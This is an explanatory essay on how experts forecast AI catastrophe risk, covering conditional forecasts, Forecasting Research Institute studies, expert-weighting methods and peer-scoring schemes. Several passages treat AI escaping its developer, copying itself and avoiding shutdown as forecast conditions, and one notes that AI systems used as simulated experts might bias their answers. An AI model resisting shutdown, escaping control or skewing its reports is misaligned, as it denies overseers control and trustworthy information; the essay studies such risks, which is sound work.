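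De Finetti's argument doesn't forbid this change of mind, because it covers only the prices a person states at one time. She also shouldn't always defer to her later self. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash likely once she is on board, but that is no reason to think so now. Carlsmith also warns against sticking to an old number for the sake of consistency. He thinks it is best to "just say oops" if the number was too low.

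### What would change a forecaster's mind by 2030?

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for events like C in its 2023 project with forecasters who disagreed about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online and held moderated video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

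Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for events that might change people's estimates. Every two weeks, the researchers turned about 11 of the best into precise questions, and participants spent roughly ten minutes answering each one. Participants then spent about an hour on each of four questions, three of which were due to resolve by 2030.

Participants gave P(C) and P(D | C) for every question. The researchers calculated P(D | ¬C) from those answers and the overall estimate, P(D), so they did not test whether participants would have given a coherent figure themselves.

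The most informative question for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. The median worried participant would drop from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates by 2030. Sceptics would learn most from whether the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction by AI had reached 5%. Anyone can check whether such events happen, but the researchers and superforecasters would need evidence of their own to change their estimates. Some popular topics were irrelevant to the median participant in both groups, who would not change their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4% or more until 2030, or if the government made testing AI systems compulsory.

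To find questions that might reduce the disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every worried participant. The best question for 49 of the 121 pairs was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. These are the answers of the pair in the middle of the ranking, under the aliases that the researchers gave them:

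| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, before the answer is known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Evaluators find these abilities by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If evaluators find the abilities, the two will disagree more than before, because Yael's estimate will rise and Blake's will barely move. They will disagree less only if evaluators don't find them. The researchers combined the two forecasts of C into a single probability of 22%. With that weight, the expected gap is 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. (Rosenberg and colleagues print 21.48, apparently because they applied a 5.35% reduction measured on a logarithmic scale to the gap in percentage points.)

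Yael doesn't expect even this much agreement. At Yael's 31.5% probability for the alarming result, the average gap is still 22.7 points, because Yael can't expect to become less worried on average. Blake expects the gap to shrink by almost two points, but only because Blake thinks the alarming result is less likely than Yael does.

The sceptics' low estimates are one reason why the questions had so little effect. Under Carlsmith's limit, someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%. Another reason is that the groups disagreed mainly about what will happen after 2030. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics'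 was 30%.

The wording of C may also hide a disagreement. If two people are asked to suppose that an AI has resisted being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless program that meets the definition on a technicality, so they give probabilities for different events.

Several surprises together might have a larger effect than any single one. The Forecasting Research Institute did not ask about combinations and does not know how strongly the events are related. If the discovery that AI can copy itself made several other warning signs much more likely, observing all of them would have a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.

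The debate had little effect on either group's estimates. Over the eight weeks, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited new attention to AI from politicians and the public rather than anything the sceptics had said.

### Conditional trees

A tree divides an estimate at more than one event. Our expert, at 12% if an AI escapes its developer, might next ask whether governments manage to shut such systems down within a year. If she gives failure a 40% chance after an escape, her tree could look like this:

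| What happens | Probability of this branch | Catastrophe by 2100 | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape, and governments fail | 12% | 24% | 2.88 points |
| Escape, and governments succeed | 18% | 4% | 0.72 points |
| No escape | 70% | 2% | 1.4 points |

The contributions add up to 5%, and the two branches with an escape average 12%, as before. An official can also see from the tree that this expert's estimate depends less on whether an AI escapes than on what governments do afterwards.

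For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, as well as three superforecasters. They asked each person for the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, and then for events with at least a 10% chance that would substantially change their estimate. When events were arranged in a tree, the 10% could be conditional on an earlier event. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, which eight superforecasters rated by giving their own forecasts.

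They compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best of them asked whether AI systems would deprive many people of basic freedoms, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's adult citizens from voting. Learning the answer would reduce a rater's expected logarithmic penalty by 3.6%, compared with less than 0.3% for the best popular question.

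The interviews clearly helped, though the raters were few, mostly sceptical and working quickly. But a question that removes 3.6% of the expected penalty leaves almost all of it in place. The popular questions were also a low standard for comparison, because people had chosen them because they were interesting in themselves, not as clues to extinction.

The public can also try the method in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). Visitors forecast four of the events, and then the collapse of humanity if each one does or does not happen. The series closes on July 1, 2100.

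### A warning sign that came early

In 2025 one of these conditions came true years before most forecasters expected it. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, had asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for 2028, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments.

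An expert who gave exactly these two figures can't have given the match more than a 20% chance, since 20% of 1.5% is already the full 0.3%. Most participants thought the match was unlikely soon, and the median respondent expected it after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

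If the experts had reacted as they said they would, their estimates should have risen about fivefold. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, conducted after o3 had passed the test. Their median estimate of the probability of an epidemic in 2028 was again 0.3%, which suggests that the predicted rise did not happen.

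This is only weak evidence that people don't change their minds as they predict. Most of the sample were not biosecurity experts. The new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should if anything have raised the answer. Some participants may not have heard about o3, and others may have expected safeguards to help. In the earlier study, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but fell back to 0.4% if AI companies blocked misuse and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders.

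The test may also have been a poorer warning sign than the experts thought. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete all three core tasks, against 12% of those without it. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Later models may help novices more, but in this trial, access to AI that matched virologists on the test did not detectably increase the share of novices who completed the core tasks.

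When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimated probability of an epidemic, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change was in a sensible direction, and the forecasters' estimates for possible future trials were closer together than before. But they had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial's results may not fully explain these changes.

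### How good were the near-term forecasts?

Forecasts of nearer events could also support a distant estimate by showing whose judgement to trust. One purpose of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was to find out whether people who are more accurate on short-range questions tend to hold a particular view of long-range risks. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups did much better than members of the public, but individuals in both groups failed to beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

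On AI the experts did better, although both groups underestimated its progress. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
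| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The surprising speed at which language models improved probably explains all four outcomes, so the evidence may be little stronger than a single row of the table, which favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by between two and four to one. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the columns, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to one.

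Even a much larger advantage would not show that the experts were right about extinction. Their median estimate was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A forecaster can be badly wrong about a nearer event while thinking that it has little to do with the distant one. In the 2023 project, the median sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and at 0.10% if it didn't. Someone with those views could have been very surprised by the olympiad result and still had almost no reason to worry more.

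Among all participants, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-range risk. Accurate forecasters may still have special insight into the distant future, because thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of skill, which makes any real correlation look weaker. But for now, these results give no basis for choosing between 3% and 0.38%.

More questions will resolve in 2030. If one side of the 2023 project turns out to have been mostly right about AI by then, the Forecasting Research Institute considers it an open question how much more we should trust that side's estimate for 2100.

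### How many forecasts would reveal an exaggerated risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any track record could help. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster could greatly exaggerate tiny risks without anyone noticing from the scores. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never reports less than ε = 1%, so a one-in-a-million event gets 1%.

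The calculation assumes that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the floor affects only one forecast in a hundred. When the true probability is p, reporting ε adds (ε − p)² to the expected Brier penalty. This averages ε²/3 over the affected events, and therefore ε³/3 over all events. The same steps for the logarithmic score give roughly ε²/4. With a floor of 1%, the honest forecaster's expected advantage is tiny:

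- Brier score: 0.00000033 per forecast
- Logarithmic score: 0.000025 per forecast

Luck makes the scores vary by far more than this advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). To make this smaller than the advantage, N has to be of the order of 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million forecasts) for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) for the Brier score. Their estimates leave out constant factors. With those included, a 95% chance of ranking the honest forecaster higher requires about two billion forecasts for the logarithmic score and two trillion for the Brier score.

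These large numbers also assume that the two forecasters predict different sets of events, so most of the noise comes from one of them having luckier events than the other. If they forecast the same events, their scores are identical for 99% of the events, and this luck cancels out. Roughly 100,000 forecasts would then be enough under either score.

A tournament could do better still by asking only about rare events. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, we have good reason to think she exaggerates, because that would happen only 5% of the time if each probability were really 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call such exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable".

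Their conclusion is still reasonable for AI. Independent events are hard to find in a field where one breakthrough can change dozens of outcomes. And a forecaster who exaggerates the risk of bank failures or military coups may not exaggerate the risk of extinction, so researchers would have to assume her errors carry over.

### The probability that stays untested

A sceptic might agree with the expert from the start of this section that C has a 30% chance, but put catastrophe at 0.12% if C happens and 0.02% if it doesn't. His overall estimate would be 0.05%, a hundredth of hers. In 2030 both will receive the same score for their forecast of C. If C happens, their estimates of catastrophe will be 12% and 0.12%, still a hundredfold apart. If C doesn't happen, their bets on a catastrophe after C will be void, and those two estimates will remain untested.

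Adding more events to the chain makes more of the expert's probabilities testable, but not the last one. If an AI does escape its developer, people will soon see whether governments can shut it down, and can score the 40% chance of failure she gave. But her 24% for catastrophe after such a failure will remain untested. However finely she divides the path, its last step leads to an outcome with no past cases, and that step can account for most of the disagreement.

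Researchers can sometimes examine a link directly, as the trial with novices did for the step from test scores to laboratory skill. They can also check whether people keep to their conditional forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this from 2030, as their questions begin to resolve. If the expert moves to 12% after an escape, as she said she would, then 12% was an honest account of how she would react. Its quality as an estimate of the danger depends on her reasons for thinking that an escape would lead to catastrophe, which a correct forecast of the escape doesn't test.

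## Can structured procedures and peer scoring replace the missing outcome?

When an expert gives a 24% probability of catastrophe after governments fail to shut down an AI, the outcome won't be known in time to score the estimate. Safety engineers often face questions like this, and they try to improve the answers by controlling how they choose experts, question them and combine their estimates. Economists have instead designed ways to pay each expert based on what other experts say, without waiting for the event.

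### The IDEA procedure

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Each expert studies the question and gives a private estimate. The experts then see the group's estimates and discuss their reasons, but they don't have to agree. Afterwards each gives a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these, usually by averaging.

For each quantity, an expert states the lowest and highest plausible values, her best guess, and her confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Experts choose different levels of confidence, so the organiser rescales their ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert's best guess for next year's cyberattacks on a company is 10, with limits of 5 and 20, and she is 50% confident that the true number lies between them. To get an 80% range, the organiser multiplies each limit's distance from the best guess by 80/50, which gives 2 to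 26.

This rescaling works badly for the probability of a catastrophe. An expert who says 5%, with 60% confidence in limits of 1% and 20%, would get a 90% range of −1% to 27.5%. More fundamentally, nobody can ever check limits on the probability of a single catastrophe, whereas people can count next year's attacks and see whether the total falls between the limits.

Discussion can catch misreadings, such as an expert dividing 100% among three periods when the question asks for cumulative probabilities. But it can also spread one persuasive person's mistake to the whole group, and nothing in the procedure rewards experts for being right.

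### Weighting experts by their test results

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field, which the organiser knows the answers to but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values that she thinks the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the answers will fall below her lowest value, 45% in each of the two intervals between her values, and 5% above her highest.

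Let pᵢ be these expected shares and sᵢ the actual ones. The analyst measures the mismatch over N questions as

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by bad luck, which the analyst finds from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are two imaginary experts who have each answered 20 questions:

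| | Below her 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above her 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious expert | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Overconfident expert | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how informative her answers are. This score rises as she concentrates her probability in a smaller part of the plausible range. Her weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration falls below a cut-off. The overconfident expert would still get only about 1% of the total weight if her answers were twice as informative as the cautious expert's.

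Climate scientists have used the method to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber, Cooke and colleagues published the combined judgements of 22 experts. For 5°C of warming, the median estimate of this rise by 2100 was 51 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. For 2°C, the median was 26 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 81 centimetres. A single best guess would have left out the upper figures, which a planner building a sea wall needs most.

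Nobody will know until 2100 how good those estimates are, but researchers can check the method by calculating the weights from answers to some of the test questions and seeing how well the weighted group does on the rest. In 2008 Robert Clemen found that weighting by performance beat equal weights in nine of 14 past studies, which could easily be luck. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke found that it did better in 26 of 33 newer studies, which would happen by luck less than one time in a thousand. So weighting probably helps when the test questions resemble the question of interest.

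Test questions about last decade's ice-sheet melting resemble questions about next decade's, because the same physics governs both. It is much harder to write test questions that resemble questions about human extinction. Questions about AI benchmark scores are an obvious candidate, but in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on questions with known answers had almost no correlation with estimates of long-range risk. If that holds for other panels, weighting experts by accuracy would tend to leave the average estimate of catastrophe roughly unchanged.

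### From benchmark scores to damage

Engineers also split a question that no expert can answer well into smaller ones. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They choose a scenario by combining a type of attacker, a target and a kind of attack. They then split the yearly damage into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. To get the chance of success, they multiply the probabilities of several steps, such as getting into a network and then avoiding detection.

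The analysts first estimate these parameters for attackers who don't use AI, and then for attackers who do. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 4% | 9% |
| Damage per success | $3 million | $3 million |
| Expected yearly damage | $6 million | $26 million |

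To fill in the right-hand column, the analysts need to know what a given AI model adds. They take a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing models, and rank its tasks by difficulty. They then ask experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest a model can reliably solve, and to estimate each parameter for attackers who have that model. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve relating benchmark score to each parameter, which the analysts can use to estimate the parameter for a new model from its score.

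The experts follow the IDEA procedure. A computer then draws thousands of possible values for the parameters and calculates the damage for each draw. It takes all the values in a draw from the same expert, which avoids the mistake of multiplying one expert's answer for one step by another's answer for the next.

To check their baseline figures, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, three of which they had secretly falsified. He objected to all three, which is a good sign that a specialist can recognise a badly wrong number in a field with plenty of past attacks. A reviewer of a scenario in which AI escapes human control would have no such record, and Murray and colleagues note that this scenario has no baseline without AI.

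### Language models as experts

Human experts may need up to a month of part-time work to complete one scenario, so Murray and colleagues also tried simulated experts. They had a language model write profiles of five cybersecurity specialists, such as the leader of a team that stages attacks to test a company's defences. A model playing each specialist then analysed the benchmark task, gave an estimate and explained it. The researchers averaged the five estimates.

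The simulated experts passed several tests. They identified the harder tasks, estimated that attackers would get more help from models that could solve those tasks, and adjusted their estimates sensibly when the analysts described stronger defences. When the analysts swapped one benchmark for another that measured similar skills, the estimates of AI's effect stayed within 3.6 percentage points. The simulated experts' trends and reasons closely matched those of one group of human experts, but not those of a second group. In a comparison of total harm, they also differed from the humans on how much a model that had mastered one of the benchmarks would help an attacker.

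These results show that the simulated experts are consistent. They say little about accuracy, because the two human groups disagreed and nobody knows which was right. Averaging five of them may also add little. If several estimates have the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the errors in individual estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the average of five estimates has 84% of the variance of a single one, and the average of a thousand still has 80%. Estimates from five characters played by one language model probably have highly correlated errors, because they all rely on the same training data.

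Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop on AI risk modelling where 22 specialists discussed the same difficulties. The workshop's report, which Murray co-wrote, warns that simulated experts make the exercise circular, because analysts are using AI systems to judge the danger of similar AI systems. More capable systems might also recognise what the questions are for and bias their answers. The report doesn't rule the method out, since human specialists are scarce, but it calls for human oversight and tests against known results.

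Its other objections also apply to human experts. Most models treat the parameters as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out weak, with ten attempts a year and a 1% chance of success, or strong, with 100 attempts a year and a 10% chance. The expected number of successful attacks a year is halfway between 0.1 and 10, or about 5. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance of success gives only about 3. Modelling every link between parameters isn't practical, because ten parameters have 45 pairs.

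The scenarios also cover only part of what could go wrong, so their total is closer to a lower limit than to a best estimate. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough needs an upper limit. An AI catastrophe is the extreme case of a risk dominated by rare, enormous losses. Murray and colleagues say their method probably understates such risks and recommend modelling them separately.

### Paying experts to predict one another

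None of these procedures gives an expert a financial reason to be honest. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a payment that doesn't depend on the outcome. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends the method for forecasts of existential risk. Because the organiser can pay within weeks, forecasters no longer have an incentive to report a zero probability of extinction just because nobody could collect a payment afterwards.

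If the penalty is the squared distance between her report q and the other team's median M, she expects a penalty of

E[(q − M)²] = (q − E[M])² + Var(M).

She does best by reporting E[M], the median she expects from the other team. This is her honest probability only if she expects that team to agree with her on average.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after working hard. All three outcomes are equilibria, meaning no forecaster can gain by changing only her own answer. Working hard becomes the only equilibrium if one forecaster always does it, the others know this, the prize is worth the effort, and everyone believes hard work leads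 to the same answer.

The method did well in a randomised trial. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the price of oil and COVID-19 cases in India. Some could win a prize for accuracy, others could win one for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third group entered a lottery unrelated to accuracy. Those who tried to match the panel were about as accurate in their central forecasts as those with a prize for accuracy, and both groups did better than the lottery group. On a measure that used their whole range of forecasts, the prize for accuracy worked slightly better.

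Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that this differed somewhat from the method the researchers propose. The participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, who were competing for an accuracy prize, so the participants' target was tied to the truth. That would not be true if two panels were guessing each other's views on extinction.

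### Agreement on the wrong number

In the summer of 2020, Karger, Monrad and colleagues used the method on a question that nobody could settle. Two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They thought a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, more than 40,000.

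Nobody can observe what the policies would have done, but the forecasts that assumed no new policy can be compared with reported deaths. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the United States reported almost 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The forecasters had used many of the same epidemiological models and news reports, so agreement between the teams did not protect them from a shared error. The ranking of the policies may still be sound, since a forecaster can be wrong about the total and right about which policy saves more lives. Later research supported the low ranking for bans on large gatherings but gave weaker support for stay-at-home orders.

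AI experts also have a published number to copy. Suppose everyone knows that a survey found a median probability of 5% for extinction by AI, but an expert who has studied the subject believes the probability is 20%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the arguments that convinced her also convinced the other team, in which case its median will be 20%. Otherwise it will stay at 5%. She expects a median of 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5%, or 9.5%, so she should report 9.5% if she is scored against that median.

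But a convinced team would reason in the same way and report 9.5% instead of 20%. She should then expect a median of 6.4%, or 5.4% if the team foresees that too. This process stops only at 5%, the solution to x = 0.3x + 0.7 × 5%. The payment therefore leads her to repeat the survey's figure even though her research changed her mind.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues avoid this in their mathematical model by assuming that forecasters know nothing about the quantity before they do their research. Each forecaster's finding is then her best guess at what the others will find. For practical use, they recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that the whole team misses it. Sharing information this way helps with facts, which spread easily, but much less with arguments that half the experts have already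 heard and rejected.

### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a payment that rewards unpopular opinions too. Each person chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the group will choose each one. Let x̄ₖ be the share that chooses answer k, ȳₖ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share, and yₖ one person's own prediction. If she chooses answer j, her score is

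ln(x̄ⱼ / ȳⱼ) + Σₖ x̄ₖ ln(yₖ / x̄ₖ).

The first term rewards her if her answer is more common than the group predicted. The second is highest, at zero, when she predicts the shares exactly.

Suppose 100 experts say whether they put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Everyone predicts that 25 will say yes, but 40 do. The first term of the score is ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, for those who said yes, and ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, for those who said no. Everyone loses 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction, so the totals are 0.42 for those who said yes and −0.28 for those who said no.

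The scoring rewards honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. Someone who is worried about AI should expect worry to be a little more common than someone who isn't worried would expect. She therefore thinks the group will underestimate how many people share her view, so her true answer has the best expected score. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium if the group is large, everyone else is honest, and all members start from the same prior and would draw the same conclusions about the group from holding a given opinion.

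This incentive disappears once a survey has published the share of experts who give each answer. In the AI Impacts survey, 47% of one group gave a probability of at least 10%. If a similar group then predicts that 47% will say yes, and 47% do, the first term is ln 1, or zero, for both answers, and nobody gains by being honest. The score also does not depend on the actual danger. The worried experts in the example scored higher because there were more of them than people expected, and they would have scored just as high if the danger were negligible.

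Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such payment rules and concluded that the evidence that they work is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet for science, policy or business. The main reason is their complexity. People can't respond to an incentive they don't understand, and few survey respondents would understand the formula above.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, treat the last forecast in a market as a substitute for the outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and the others earn money if they moved the forecast closer to the final one. If the forecast was q′ before a trader changed it to q, and the final forecast is r, she receives

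r ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′)).

Suppose each point of score is worth $100 and a forecaster raises the market's forecast from 5% to 10%. If the market closes at 12%, she gains about $3.60. If it closes at 5%, she loses about $1.70. If everyone repeats the previous forecast to save effort, nobody earns anything, which is better than a rule that pays people for matching each other.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under five assumptions. All traders are rational, indifferent to risk, and know this about one another. They start from a common prior. Different private information always leads to different probabilities. The traders' information is independent given the true outcome. Each trader's information is at least slightly informative but never decisive. The final trader then has so much independent information that her forecast is a good stand-in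 for the truth, and no earlier trader can gain by misleading her.

The assumption of independence is very unrealistic for AI catastrophe. Suppose each of 100 experts has an independent finding that is worrying with 60% probability if a catastrophe is coming and with 40% probability if it isn't. If 60 findings are worrying and 40 are reassuring, a market that starts at 5% should end at 99.4%. With enough traders, the final forecast would be almost certain to approach 0% or 100%, which would mean that today's experts jointly know almost for sure whether a catastrophe is coming. In reality, they have read many of the same papers. If all 100 had only read the same worrying paper, and it was as strong as one of these findings, the right final forecast would be 7.3%. The market would pay traders for treating their shared reading as independent evidence and becoming extremely confident together.

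The assumption of a common prior is no more plausible. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with a common prior can't disagree if each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows it, and so on. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, the sceptics and the worried participants learned one another's views in detail and still disagreed widely at the end. Suppose a sceptic enters a market that stands at 20% and expects worried traders to return it there. He loses $88 if he honestly reports 0.1% and they do so, but nothing if he leaves the forecast at 20%.

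*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling a market on evidence instead of on the final forecast. Traders submit evidence along with their forecasts. Once enough evidence has accumulated, the organiser draws the winning answer in a lottery that favours the answer with more supporting evidence. The design suits the paper's main example, deciding which of two AI models is better at a task, because each piece of evidence is a test question that a model gets right or wrong.

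An argument about human extinction doesn't count for or against in the same way. The lottery's odds also depend on a setting the organiser chooses. If 60% of the evidence supports one of two answers and 40% supports the other, the first answer wins 55% of the time at one setting and 88% of the time at another. To make money, a trader has to forecast the lottery. But the market would at least leave a public record of the experts' reasons, which a median doesn't provide.

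### Effort, honesty, consistency and accuracy

The best evidence for peer scoring is that it gets people to put in more effort. In the 2021 trial, people who were trying to match the superforecasters spent a median of 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 for the lottery group. Paying for that extra effort is worthwhile when an expert would otherwise type the first round number that comes to mind.

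The evidence on honesty is mixed. After the COVID-19 tournament, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, but only by about 15% on average. They had little reason to distort their forecasts further, since they expected the other team to forecast well. An AI expert with an unusual opinion would have a much stronger reason to misreport it.

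Peer scoring can penalise consistency. A panel's median probabilities can break the addition rule even when each member's probabilities are coherent, so a forecaster who predicted the medians perfectly could win the top prize with incoherent probabilities. An interviewer who asks about related events and points out any conflict promotes consistency better, without any payment.

Accuracy requires some link to actual outcomes. Cooke's method provides it through test questions with known answers, and the 2021 trial provided it through superforecasters who could win a prize for being right. Without such a link, peer scoring can show what experts expect other experts to say, but it cannot correct a mistake they all share.

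Some parts of a risk estimate can still be checked against a real outcome. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule rewards honesty even if there is only a small chance that anyone will check the answer. A researcher who could test any of ten parameters, but had money for only one trial, could collect the experts' estimates for all ten and then pick one at random to test. Each estimate would have a one-in-ten chance of receiving a real score, and making the prize ten times as large would restore the full incentive. The trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with and without AI could have settled one such parameter, but there is no trial that could test the step from a failed shutdown to the end of humanity.

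## What should be done when experts differ a hundredfold?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 combined structured discussion with peer scoring, in the hope that people who disagreed about threats to humanity would persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October with 169 participants. Williams, who described its findings on biological risks, reports that 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The organisers recruited the experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

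In the first of the tournament's four stages, participants forecast alone. In the second, they joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third, the two groups worked in mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team could read another team's reasoning. Each team wrote up the best argument for its median forecast, along with arguments for higher and lower figures. The organisers rewarded accuracy on nearer-term questions, but on questions about years after 2030 they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. They also gave prizes for written reasons that persuaded others.

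Extinction meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the median was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports. For extinction caused by AI, the answers were spread out like this:

| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | A quarter gave no more than | Median | A quarter gave at least |
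|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the 12% in the top right of the table is at least a hundred times the near-zero figure in the bottom left. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, and a quarter of them gave a lower figure than the median superforecaster.

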